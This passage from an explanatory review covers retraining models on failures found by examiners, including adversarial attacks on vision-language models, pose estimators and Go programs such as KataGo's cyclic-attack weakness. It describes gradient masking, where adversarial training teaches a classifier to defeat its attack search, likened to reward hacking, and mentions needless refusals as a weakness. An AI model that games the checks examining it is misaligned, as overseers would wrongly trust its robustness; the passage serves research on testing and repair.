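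One model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, correctly predicted the result of a move 81% of the time from text and 50% from a picture. It gave the correct row and column of a marked square 83% of the time from text and 23% from a picture, and printing row and column numbers on the picture raised the latter to 75%. Its main difficulty was apparently counting rows and columns. The other four models predicted moves badly even from text, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models had trouble applying the rules.

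They then tested the diagnosis by training only the vision part of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to read boards, which raised the model's success rate at Sokoban from 5.8% to 20.4%. Before any training, it had solved 32.4% when given the boards as text, so better reading closed a little over half of the gap. The improvement also carried over to a maze game that the model had not trained on, where its success rate rose from 14% to 67%. The same training data did not help a model whose problem was with the rules, and showing Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking full solutions did not help it either.

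This answers most of Rozen and colleagues' objection, because Zhang and colleagues predicted which training would help, checked that other training didn't, and measured the effect on a different task. Doing so required much more than a failure set. They also had a text version of every board, a program that gave the right answer at each step, and several models with different weaknesses to compare.

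## Does retraining on the failures repair the weakness?

Retraining has repaired the weakness only if the model also gets new inputs of the kind it used to get wrong right, and hasn't become worse at anything else. Success on the failures used for retraining is weak evidence of a repair, because a model will usually get inputs right after training on them.

Suppose a model is right on a share $a$ of ordinary inputs, and retraining repairs a share $r$ of its errors and breaks a share $b$ of its right answers. Its new accuracy is

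$$a_{\text{new}} = a(1-b) + (1-a)\,r$$

The usual measure of success is the repair rate, the share of previously failed inputs, kept out of training, that the retrained model gets right. It estimates $r$, the share of the model's errors that retraining repairs, but not $b$, the share of its right answers that retraining breaks, because the original model got all of these inputs wrong. Breakages matter more when the original model was more accurate. If a model is right 99% of the time, repairing 80% of its errors adds 0.8 percentage points to its accuracy, while breaking only 1% of its right answers subtracts 0.99.

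### Retraining pose estimators

Liu and colleagues retrained three of the four pose estimators they had examined. Forty agents searched for failures, and the simulator rendered 500 poses from each failure region they found. During retraining, 10% of the examples came from these renderings and 90% from the original training data. The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, was a twentieth of its original value.

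The retraining was not strictly a single round, because the search ran again before each pass through the data, first with an examiner limited to mild poses and later with one that could try extreme poses. But Liu and colleagues compare the programs only before and after all the retraining.

The tests used everyday photographs, images of professional dancers, and a set of the dancers' more extreme poses. The table shows the average joint error of PARE, the most robust of the programs. The second column gives the share of agents that found a failure when the examiner searched again.

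| Added training images | Agents that found a failure | Everyday photographs | Dance images | Extreme dance poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 81.8 mm | 99.2 mm | 117.5 mm |
| Random poses | 69.5% | 79.8 mm | 95.1 mm | 115.5 mm |
| Failures from the easy examiner | 65.4% | 74.4 mm | 105.1 mm | 129.8 mm |
| Failures from the hard examiner | 46.7% | 81.2 mm | 86.9 mm | 107.1 mm |
| Failures from easy, then harder examiners | 48.4% | 77.5 mm | 87.4 mm | 109.8 mm |

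With the full schedule (last row), the error fell on all three sets of real images, even though every added image was a rendering. This is better evidence that the simulated failures reflect real weaknesses than the few hand-picked dance photographs that Liu and colleagues matched to them.

Some of the gain comes simply from training on more poses. As a control, Liu and colleagues added the same number of poses from the whole search space, whether or not PARE failed on them. This achieved nearly half of the improvement on everyday photographs and about a third on dance images.

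The search looks better on a second measure, which rotates and rescales the predicted skeleton to fit the true one before measuring the distance. This removes errors in the body's overall orientation and size and leaves errors in the pose itself. By this measure, retraining PARE on random poses left its error on dance images unchanged at 62.4 mm, while retraining on the found failures lowered it to 59.8 mm.

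Retraining on the failures found by the easy examiner, which searched a much smaller space, gave the best result on everyday photographs. PARE's error fell to 74.4 mm, about the same as for a version trained on real photographs from that collection, but it rose by 6 mm on dance images and by 12 mm on extreme poses. Retraining on the hard examiner's failures greatly reduced the error on dance images but barely reduced it on everyday photographs. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger model would benefit more from both.

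The aligned measure suggests another possible reason, because on that measure training with the easy examiner reduced PARE's error on dance images from 62.4 to 60.0 mm. PARE apparently got better at limbs and worse at estimating which way the body faces or how large it is. The easy examiner could not turn the people in its pictures left or right, while the hard examiner could turn them by up to 72 degrees either way. PARE may therefore have learned to predict that people face the camera. This explanation is uncertain, since the same training helped on everyday photographs, where people don't all face the camera either.

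Retraining brought large improvements but did not remove the weakness. After the full schedule, 48.4% of the agents in a new search still found a failure, and the average failure region had shrunk from 3.9 to 3.0 radians. For SPIN, a weaker program, the share of agents that found a failure fell from 95.0% to 76.6%, which is about PARE's level before any retraining.

### A high repair rate and a small gain

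Qi and Wang measured what retraining made worse as well as what it fixed. They took the vision-language model whose failures they had collected and filtered, and retrained it on 12,000 failed pairs of yes/no questions. The pairs were divided equally among five types: the presence of an object, its colour or another attribute, its position relative to another object, the number of objects, and negated statements. Each training answer gave the yes or no first and then the fact, as in "No, there is one truck, not six."

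They mixed these pairs one to one with 12,000 ordinary tasks, such as describing a photograph or reading a chart, to preserve what the model could already do, a technique called replay. For two-thirds of the ordinary tasks, the target was the model's own answer from before retraining. The training adjusted a small set of added weights, about 1% of the total, and left the part of the model that processes images frozen.

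Qi and Wang measured the repair rate on 1,500 filtered failures on photographs that were not in the training data. They also tested the retrained model on 747 of the randomly drawn pairs that one of them had labelled. As before, a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right.

| Training | Held-out failures repaired | Accuracy on pairs drawn regardless of failure | Right answers broken |
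|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 87.4% | – |
| Filtered failures and replay | 82.8% | 92.4% | 4.9% |
| Unfiltered failures and replay | 76.0% | 80.8% | 17.6% |
| Random filtered pairs and replay | 73.4% | 92.0% | 4.3% |
| Replay only | 9.9% | 85.3% | 3.5% |

The 5-point gain looks small beside the 82.8% repair rate partly because a model that starts at 87.4% can gain at most 12.6 points. On the randomly drawn pairs, the retrained model corrected 74% of its earlier errors, which isn't far below 82.8%, but it also got wrong 4.9% of the pairs it had previously answered correctly. It corrected about 69 pairs and made new errors on about 32, which cancelled nearly half of the benefit.

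The third row shows that the repair rate can be badly misleading. The model trained on unfiltered failures ended up 6.6 points worse than it had been before any training. By the formula above, it repaired about 70% of its errors, nearly as many as the other model, but it also got many previously right answers wrong. Someone who saw only the repair rates, 83% and 76%, would conclude that filtering the failures makes a modest difference.

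Qi and Wang also show that the repair rate can be a poor guide for choosing between training recipes. They had fixed a rule in advance based on that rate, but overrode it after it picked a recipe in which the training answers were a bare yes or no. That recipe repaired 84.0% of the held-out failures, but it also made the model more inclined to answer yes when asked whether an object was in a picture, and the share of its yes answers that were right fell from 92% to 81%.

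### Right answers without the picture

A model can repair many failures by learning how the questions are worded. To find out how many, Qi and Wang trained simple classifiers on the text of the training failures, without any pictures. These classifiers answered both questions correctly on 73.2% of the held-out failures.

The wording of the counting questions hints at their answers. The program that generated them uses the singular only when asking about a count of one ("Is there exactly one toilet in the image?"). Answering yes to singular questions and no to plural ones solves 79% of the held-out counting failures and 91% of the randomly drawn counting pairs.

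The giveaway in the negation questions comes from selecting failures. Each pair has a plain question and its negated version, such as whether there is a toaster to the left of a knife and whether there is *no* toaster to the left of a knife. The right answers are yes and no if the toaster is there, and no and yes if it isn't. The model's mined failures were mostly about objects that were present, including 281 of the 300 held-out negation failures. Always answering yes to the plain question and no to the negated one therefore solves 93.7% of the held-out failures, which is exactly what the text classifiers scored. On randomly drawn negation pairs, where half are about absent objects, the classifiers scored 50%.

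The retrained model learned part of this rule.

| Negation pairs drawn regardless of failure | Before retraining | Trained on filtered failures | Trained on unfiltered failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| About absent objects | 88.0% | 65.9% | 4.0% |
| All | 88.7% | 79.7% | 37.8% |

The model trained on filtered failures had a repair rate of 88.9% on held-out negation failures, so it did very well on the standard measure while getting worse at negation. The general benchmarks that Qi and Wang used during development didn't reveal the problem either. The model trained on unfiltered failures got nearly every negation about an absent object wrong, yet it scored within 0.7 points of the model trained on filtered failures on each benchmark.

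Retraining did repair the weakness on spatial relations. Accuracy on randomly drawn spatial pairs rose from 66.7% to 96.8%, mostly because the model got better at telling above from below, where its accuracy rose from 42.9% to 95.6%. It also improved from 70.8% to 97.5% on the pairs that the text classifiers got wrong, so it must have been using the picture. All of the 5-point overall gain came from spatial relations, and accuracy on the other four types together fell by 1.3 points.

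Even this repair depended partly on familiar wording. When Qi and Wang paraphrased the randomly drawn spatial questions, the retrained model scored 87.3% and the original scored 62.0%. On held-out spatial failures, new wording reduced the repair rate from 92.9% to 76.8%. The spatial test also contains only clear cases. Qi and Wang left out 221 of the 372 spatial pairs that the researcher looked at, because 153 included a question that couldn't be settled from the photograph and another 68 had the same answer to both questions.

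### Damage to other tasks, and what replay prevents

Qi and Wang then tested the model on things it hadn't trained on. One test used 103 photographs of one object under another. For a photograph of a scarf under a table, for example, they asked whether the scarf was under the table and whether it was on the table. Before retraining, the model got both answers right for 84.5% of the photographs. Afterwards that fell to 26.4%, mainly because the model now answered yes to both questions.

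The model could still tell the difference, and chose the right caption from four for every one of these photographs. The retraining had damaged how it answered a yes/no question about "on" and "under". Its spatial training pairs didn't cover those two relations, but used "above" and "below". Qi and Wang trained another version without any questions about direction, and it made the same mistake at least as often, so the "above" and "below" pairs don't seem to be the cause. They don't have a full explanation.

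In another test, the model had to choose which of two pictures matched a caption, then choose again for the opposite caption. After retraining, the share of cases with both answers right fell from 74.3% to 49.6%. The original model had typically described both pictures before choosing. The retrained model replied with a single word, and in about half of the cases it picked the same picture for both captions. Asking it to describe the pictures first recovered about 11 points on average.

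Training on the failures did not cause this drop, since a model trained on the replay tasks alone fell just as far, to 48.4%. When Qi and Wang replaced some of the picture descriptions in the replay with two-picture tasks, the model recovered an average of 12 points over five training runs, with gains ranging from 3 to 29. Replay therefore protects the abilities it exercises and can harm others.

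Leaving replay out made the model much worse. It did slightly better on the two main measures, repairing 84.1% of the held-out failures and scoring 93.6% on the randomly drawn pairs. But when asked whether objects were in a picture, it said yes 65% of the time instead of 44%, and a third of those yes answers were wrong. It also scored 15 points lower than the version with replay on a benchmark of visual details. A team that tested only old failures and ordinary questions of the same kind would have concluded that replay was unnecessary.

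In a fixed training budget, every replayed example displaces a failure. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) measures this trade-off in a language model. The method samples several answers to each problem and trains on problems where an early attempt failed but a later one succeeded. The corrections carried over to failures for which the search had found no right answer, which is a good sign that the model learned more than the particular cases. Most of the benefit came from the first few attempts. The hardest failures, where a right answer turned up only between the fifth and eighth attempts, were a poor use of the training budget, because replacing replay with them corrected more errors but also broke more right answers.

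### Failures compared with other training data

Finding failures with an examiner takes many queries, so training on them should improve a model more than training on the same number of examples chosen without an examiner. It did for PARE. In Qi and Wang's experiment, it had little advantage except on the failures themselves. Training on random pairs that had passed the same filter gave 92.0% on the ordinary test, 0.8 points below training on the failures. Each figure came from a single training run, so the difference could easily be chance.

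One reason is that the model failed so often. Even the training set of 12,000 random pairs contained about 2,700 failures (22.9%). For a model that fails once in 10,000 inputs, a random set of the same size would contain about one. Searching for failures should therefore matter more for a model that rarely fails, though Qi and Wang didn't test one.

Training on the random pairs also weakened the model in one area. Many of the pairs were negations about whether an absent object was present, and the model's accuracy on that kind stayed at 96%. Only 8 of the 2,400 negation pairs were about spatial relations with absent objects, and accuracy on that kind fell from 72% to 16%. With both training sets, the model got worse at the kind of negation that was scarce in its training.

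Grari, Tomoiagă and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs*, found a larger benefit from targeting a model's weaknesses. They trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to understand three commercial contracts. The small model and a stronger one answer a question about a contract. The stronger model then compares the answers and rewrites the question to make the two models' answers differ more. After several rounds, the small model trains on the final questions, with the stronger model's answers as targets.

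| Training data | Size in tokens | Accuracy on 491 contract questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% |
| Paraphrases of the contracts | 149,000 | 71.9% |
| Hard questions written without using the small model | 147,000 | 75.8% |
| Text about how the contracts' terms relate (EntiGraph) | 6.7 million | 79.6% |
| Questions aimed at the small model's errors | 96,000 | 82.7% |

The most useful comparison is with the hard questions. Training on those questions produced about half of the gain, and targeting the small model's errors added another 7 points with less data. Some of those 7 points may come from the rewriting itself. In one of Grari and colleagues' examples, several rounds of rewriting turn a simple question about confidentiality into a sprawling one about liability, industry standards and hypothetical breaches. A better control would rewrite the questions just as many times without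 using the small model's answers. Grari and colleagues also don't test whether the model got worse at anything else.

In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a weakness they had diagnosed with one they hadn't, in image classifiers that decide whether a person in a photograph is wearing lipstick. They first looked for groups that made up less than 5% of the photographs and had accuracy more than one point below average. An image generator then edited training photographs to add the rare feature, such as red hair, and another model discarded the edits that went wrong. Finally, they retrained the classifier with the new pictures included.

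Adding 1,000 pictures to a training set of 80,000 raised one classifier's accuracy from 90.7% to 91.7%. The same number of pictures from four other methods gave at most 90.9%. Yellow hair and red hair were both rare in another classifier's training data, but the classifier was weak only on yellow hair. Adding pictures of yellow hair raised accuracy on that group by 5.1 points, while adding pictures of red hair lowered accuracy on that group by 0.8 points. So rarity alone was not a good reason to add training data.

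These percentages reflect small changes in the number of correct answers. In one experiment with 10,000 added pictures, the number of red-hair photographs classified correctly rose from 559 to 567 out of 621. The same validation photographs were used to find the weak groups and to test the repair. On a group of 621, a classifier with no special weakness has about a one in five chance of scoring more than a percentage point below its average. Xu and colleagues report that the number of weak groups fell from 10 to 4, but some of the ten may have looked weak only by chance, and some of those would have recovered after any retraining.

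The best-controlled comparison is older and used people as the examiners. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions about the same short Wikipedia passages, either with or without a language model to fool. Workers with a model, either BERT or ELECTRA, earned a bonus for every question that fooled it.

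The researchers then built three training sets with equal numbers of questions for each passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled the model, the second contained a random sample of questions from the same adversarial writers, and the third contained ordinary questions. The table shows how often BERT's answers were exactly right after training on about 11,300 questions from one of these sets. SQuAD and TriviaQA are established question sets from elsewhere. For the columns marked "mixed", the training also included 23,100 questions from an existing dataset.

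| Training questions | New questions that fooled BERT | SQuAD | SQuAD, mixed | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 34.4% | 42.6% | 47.6% | 16.1% | 21.9% |
| Random, from adversarial writers | 37.7% | 51.9% | 53.4% | 24.7% | 28.6% |
| Ordinary | 33.6% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 28.6% | 30.9% |

Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial questions and hurt elsewhere. BERT scored significantly higher on 9 of 12 outside question sets when trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones, and the difference was more than 10 points on 6 of them. Questions that fooled the model were also generally worse training data than randomly chosen questions from the same writers.

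The likely reason is that a failure set doesn't represent the whole task. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so writers who wanted the bonus avoided them. Among 1,130 questions that fooled BERT, only 50 began with "when", compared with 148 among the ordinary questions. Training on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gives a model few examples of some common types of question. This explanation also fits the exception, since adversarial training often helped on DROP, an outside set that people had also written to defeat a model.

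Adding the existing dataset to the training data narrowed the gaps and was essential for performance on that dataset. BERT correctly answered 34.5% of the existing dataset's questions after training only on questions that had fooled it, and 72.2% after training on the mixture. The replay results support much the same conclusion. However, this experiment differs somewhat from the others because each model learned the task from the new questions, instead of being retrained after it had already learned the task.

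These results suggest that it matters which failures a model is retrained on, though they don't settle whether found failures are better training data in general. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) describes a program that sorts a model's failures into groups and learns which groups to train on. Its reward weighs gains in robustness against forgetting and the amount of data. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the program did better than choosing groups at random or choosing those where the model was least certain.

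### The comparisons that a repair claim needs

To show that retraining repaired a weakness, an experiment has to rule out several other explanations for the better score. Each explanation needs its own comparison, and none of the five main experiments included all of these comparisons.

| Comparison | What else could explain the result | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| New failures, kept out of training | The model memorised the failures it trained on | Qi and Wang; Kaushik and colleagues |
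| Ordinary inputs | The model repaired errors but broke right answers | All five |
| Equally many examples chosen without the examiner | Any extra training data would have helped as much | All five, though Grari and colleagues matched the amount only roughly |
| Tasks that the training didn't cover | The model lost other abilities | Qi and Wang |
| A fresh search on the retrained model | The model now fails somewhere else | Liu and colleagues; Xu and colleagues, on the same photographs |

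The new failures used in these comparisons should differ from the training failures, for example in wording, as in a diagnosis by fine-tuning. On ordinary inputs, an average score can hide a loss on one kind of input. The retrained vision-language model's average of 92.4% combines a large gain on spatial relations with a serious loss on negation. Qi and Wang found the loss only because they had sampled enough negations about absent objects to score them separately.

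After retraining, the model got about a third of negations about absent objects wrong, and the program that wrote the original questions could produce thousands more such negations. Running the original mining procedure again on the retrained model would probably have found that loss quickly, even if no one had suspected it in advance.

The same search would have missed the trouble with two pictures, because it covered only questions about a single picture. It would also have missed the scarf under the table, because none of its spatial questions used the word "under". An examiner can find new damage only inside its search space, so tests on other tasks are still necessary even if a fresh search finds nothing.

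## What happens when examination and retraining alternate?

The failures that a new search finds in a retrained model can go into another round of training, as they did for Liu and colleagues' pose estimators. Adversarial training searches again at almost every step. All such loops aim for weights that keep the loss small even on the worst permitted input:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{Q}}\Big[\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\phi(g(z, s)), y(z)\big)\Big]$$

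Here $\phi$ is the examined model's weights, and everything after "min" is the examiner's score from the first section. For a frozen model, $\phi$ is constant and the search only finds the viewing conditions $s$ with the highest loss. Adversarial training also adjusts the weights to make that highest loss as small as possible. Researchers call this a min-max objective. For attacks on photographs, a small change to the pixels replaces $s$.

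The maximum depends on $\phi$, so every change to the weights requires a new search. Training also reduces only the loss that the search found, which can leave the true maximum unchanged.

A failure set becomes outdated for the same reason. After retraining, a high score on the old set shows that the old failures are gone but gives little information about the current ones.

### A loop that goes round in circles

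A small invented example shows how retraining can go on forever without progress. A classifier has to tell lamps from bowls. It has a single weight, $\phi$, between 0 and 1, which sets how much it relies on outlines rather than shading. For a lamp, the probability it gives the correct label is

$$p_{\text{above}} = 0.2 + 0.7\phi, \qquad p_{\text{below}} = 0.9 - 0.7\phi$$

With only two labels, the classifier is right when it gives the correct label a probability above 50%. Each retraining continues until the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, can't go any lower.

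| Model | $\phi$ | Lamp from above | Lamp from below | Examiner finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 90% | 20% | Failures from below |
| Retrained on failures from below | 0 | 20% | 90% | Failures from above |
| Then retrained on failures from above only | 1 | 90% | 20% | Failures from below |
| Retrained on both sets instead | 0.5 | 55% | 55% | No failures |

Each retraining on the latest failures has a repair rate of 100%, even on lamps kept out of training, but after two rounds the model is back where it started. Keeping the old failures in the training data stops the cycle. The combined loss is lowest at $\phi = 0.5$, where the classifier gets both views right. This value also solves the min-max objective.

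Training on old failures helps only if some setting of the weights gets both views right. If both probabilities were 10 points lower, $\phi = 0.5$ would give 45% for each view, and no value of $\phi$ would get both right. Fixing both failures would then require a more capable model, not more data.

### Training that spoils the search

Early work on adversarial training ran into a different problem, in which the model learned to defeat the search instead of resisting the attack. The search in question was a single-step attack. For each pixel of a photograph, it works out whether making the pixel lighter or darker would raise the loss, then changes every pixel by the largest permitted amount in that direction:

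$$x_{\text{attack}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the slope of the loss for each pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted change. If the loss rose in a straight line, this one step would find the maximum. The step also takes very little computation, which mattered for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Researchers at Google had trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on pictures from a variant of this attack, which changes each picture to raise the probability of the label to which the model had given the lowest probability. The trained model resisted single-step attacks well.

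*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that much of this resistance was illusory. A model can get a low loss on the attack's pictures in two ways. It can classify strong attack pictures correctly, or its loss can curve so sharply around each photograph that the slope there points in a useless direction and the attack produces only weak pictures. Training rewards both, because it measures the loss on whatever pictures the attack produces. The second is called gradient masking.

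Tramèr and colleagues exposed it with a small change to the attack. Before computing the slope, they moved every pixel up or down at random by half the permitted change, to get away from the sharply curved region. The table gives the error rates of three versions of Inception v3.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Single-step attack used in training | Same attack after a random step | Worst attack prepared on unseen models |
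|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 51.2% |
| On its own single-step attack pictures | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 40.8% |
| Also on attack pictures made with three other models | 24.2% | 43.3% | About the same as above | 33.4% |

Adversarial training cut the error rate by 43 points against the attack used in training, but by only 15 points when a random step was added to that attack, and by about 10 against attacks prepared on models not used in training. The random step also did more damage to the trained model than a second gradient step did (64.8% against 58.3%), which means that near the photographs, the model's own gradient was a worse guide for the attack than a random direction.

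Attack pictures prepared on the adversarially trained model were weaker, so the model had not simply become good at recognising one kind of attack picture. Inception v4, a different and undefended model, got 39.2% wrong when Tramèr and colleagues prepared the pictures on the standard Inception v3, and 31.1% wrong when they used the adversarially trained version. The researchers compare this to reward hacking, where a program achieves a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

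Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the attack pictures from other models with fixed weights, so the model being trained can't make those pictures any weaker. The last row of the table shows that the resulting model scored worse against the original training attack but better against unseen attacks. Anyone who judged the three models by the training attack alone would have picked the wrong one. The remedy was only partial, since attacks with full access to the new model still worked about as well as before.

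The other remedy is a stronger search in the inner loop, with many small steps instead of one. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes this as effective but computationally intensive, and proposes extra terms in the training loss that reduce gradient masking with less computation.

Something similar could probably happen to an examiner that uses a renderer and relies on drops in the model's confidence. If retraining left the model highly confident up to the edge of a failure region, the examiner would be much less likely to find the region, even though it would still exist.

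### Go programs and their adversaries

The most thorough test of alternating examination and retraining comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. It learns from games against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo considers before each move.

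In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary is an examiner that chooses moves instead of pictures, and a failure is a game that KataGo loses. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% even at ten million. Training the adversary took about a tenth of the computation used to train KataGo.

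Amateurs could beat the adversary, but it won against KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman Go programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses against this cyclic attack. Go looked like a favorable case because the program was already superhuman, the rules limit what an adversary can do, and people can easily explain to a beginner how to avoid the attack.

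For each program, the table compares the wins of an adversary that existed before the program was finished with those of a new adversary trained against it. The last column includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

| Examined program | Earlier adversary wins | New adversary wins | KataGo-style search in the new games | New adversary's computation, relative to the program's |
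|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 4,096 visits | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 4,096 visits | 9% |
| KataGo after nine alternating rounds | About 3% | 59% | 4,096 visits | 26% |
| New program with a transformer network | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 visits | 467% |

**Training on known positions.** KataGo's developer tried the first defense in the program's official training, starting in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of practice games began from positions typical of the cyclic attack, and later a few tenths of a percent did. The original adversary stopped winning, but Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the December 2023 version. One used another form of the cyclic attack. Another won 91% of games at 512 visits with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from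 taking stones back.

The developer added positions from both new attacks to the training data, and by May 2024 the attacks' win rates had fallen to 3% and 0%. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older adversary to the retrained program. This took 293 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), less than 1% of what KataGo's training took. The new adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, again with a cyclic attack.

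**Nine alternating rounds.** For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues built the full loop themselves, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo:

1. Retrain the program, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
2. Stop when its win rate against that adversary no longer improves, and freeze it.
3. Train the adversary further until it beats the frozen program or the computing budget for the round runs out.
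4. Go back to step 1.

Each retraining quickly repaired the latest weakness, and the program then won more than 95% of games against that round's adversary at 256 visits. It also kept beating the adversaries from all earlier rounds. The lamp classifier's cycle did not occur, probably because the training data still contained games from every earlier round. (The researchers hadn't planned this. The program's store of recent games just happened to be large enough.)

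Even without cycling, the loop didn't produce a robust program. The ninth adversary, which the program never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries outside the loop, with no access to the program's intermediate versions. At 512 visits, these adversaries won 81% and 91% of games.

All of these adversaries used cyclic attacks, which differed in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who can beat one variant can beat nearly all of them, but the program had to learn each more or less separately. Keeping old failures in the training data prevents a model from forgetting its repairs, but it doesn't make those repairs cover new variants.

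After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues found the program harder to attack at high levels of search than the original. The two outside adversaries won only about 5% of games against it when it had 4,096 visits. But it also seems to have become a weaker player, since the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

Finding failures took far more computation than repairing them. Over the nine rounds, retraining the program took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as many. In the fourth round, retraining took 8 GPU-days and training the adversary took 1,195. The researchers cut some of the searches short to save computation, and three of the adversaries did poorly against the versions of the program they were meant to beat. The ninth adversary beat those versions too, so the three had most likely got stuck on a poor strategy.

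KataGo and most similar programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. This could make it hard for them to detect that a long ring of stones is in danger. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The original adversary, which had never played against the new program, still won 2.5% of games, and an adapted one won 78%. The new program had much less training than KataGo, which explains the 467% in the table. Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause of the weakness, though a larger transformer might do better.

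Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two types. It reduced what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24%, but they measured this on 24 recorded games of the original adversary. The first two defenses also achieved a lower figure on recorded games, before new adversaries beat them.

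The weakness apparently still exists. According to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026), the Go champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing in a deliberately confused way, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Ke gave no win rates and didn't name the versions, so this is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement.

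### Twenty rounds with human examiners

Repeated rounds worked better in an experiment where the examiners were people. Kaushik and colleagues had found that one round of questions written to fool a model was usually worse training data than ordinary questions. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was too few and ran twenty. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which produced the ANLI questions, had run three rounds and reported that its models became more robust.

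Crowd workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote sentences that either followed from it or didn't. The examined model, a version of RoBERTa, had to classify each sentence. Workers earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled the model if other workers agreed on the right answer. After each round of 550 sentences, the researchers retrained the model on everything collected so far. For comparison, a second group of workers tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote sentences without any model.

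To test the results, the researchers and five other specialists wrote about 1,000 new sentences on the same paragraphs, without trying them on a model. For the first four rounds, the ordinary sentences were the best training data. Then their benefit levelled off, while the sentences written against the changing model kept helping. After twenty rounds, a model trained on those sentences made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary sentences, and did significantly better than one trained on sentences written against the unchanging model.

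The changing model probably forced the workers to look for new ideas. They fooled the unchanging model at a roughly constant rate, presumably because the same tricks kept working. Their success rate against the changing model fell, and their sentences became longer, more complex and more varied. The resulting data was also the best of the three sets for training ALBERT, a different model, so it was more than a collection of one model's quirks. Each sentence cost about twice as much to collect, but Wallace and colleagues still consider these sentences better value than a larger number of ordinary ones.

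The two experiments measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the Go result. The specialists' sentences test average performance on varied questions that nobody chose to defeat the final model. The Go researchers trained a new adversary against the final program and let it repeat whatever worked. The twentieth language model would probably do badly on that kind of test too. It got 84.4% of the specialists' sentences right, compared with 93.2% for people, so a determined worker would have had plenty of errors to find.

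The experiments also differed in how much there was to learn and how varied the examiners were. The language model had about 700 training sentences for each of only ten paragraphs, which may be enough to cover most of what people ask about them. More than a hundred workers contributed, each with their own ideas. In Go, by contrast, each adversary inside the loop started from the previous one and kept using the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues name the lack of diversity in training as one of the main gaps.

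The gains didn't extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On two established test sets with other texts, models trained on any of the three kinds of sentences did about as well as the original model.

### A catalogue of a student's weaknesses

In recent work, a large model often replaces the crowd workers. In *VisionPsy-Nano*, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with 460 million weights, small enough to run on a phone. The examiner, which they call the teacher, is Qwen3.6-27B, which is about 60 times as large. It keeps a written catalogue of the small model's weaknesses, with a severity score and sample questions for each.

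In every round, the teacher writes questions about an image that target weaknesses in the catalogue, marks the student's answers with the image in view, and rewrites the catalogue to fit the new failures. The program picks images from source $s$ with probability

$$p_s \propto \frac{0.35}{|S|} + 0.65\,\hat r_s$$

where $|S|$ is the number of image sources and $\hat r_s$ is the student's failure rate so far on images from that source. With ten sources, one with a failure rate of 60% comes up about four times as often as one with 10%. The first term ensures that no source disappears altogether. The researchers had started the catalogue with their own guesses, and the teacher eventually rewrote all of them and added categories they hadn't thought of, such as needless refusals and nonsensical arithmetic.

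The student goes through two stages of general training, then stays frozen during this search. Hashmi and colleagues then train six copies of the student, each on a different area of weakness, and merge their weights into one model. In a final stage, they look for failures in the merged model and train it to prefer good answers to bad ones. Training therefore alternates with diagnosis, though over far fewer rounds than in Go.

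The catalogue-driven repairs made a modest difference on outside tests. General training raised the student's average over 17 public benchmarks from 54.9 to 61.3 before the search for weaknesses began, and the repairs then raised it to 62.3. In a direct comparison, the best copy trained on diagnosed failures improved from 70.9 to 72.5 on reading documents, while the best copy trained on the same number of random examples fell to 70.3. In the other three areas, the two copies differed by less than a point.

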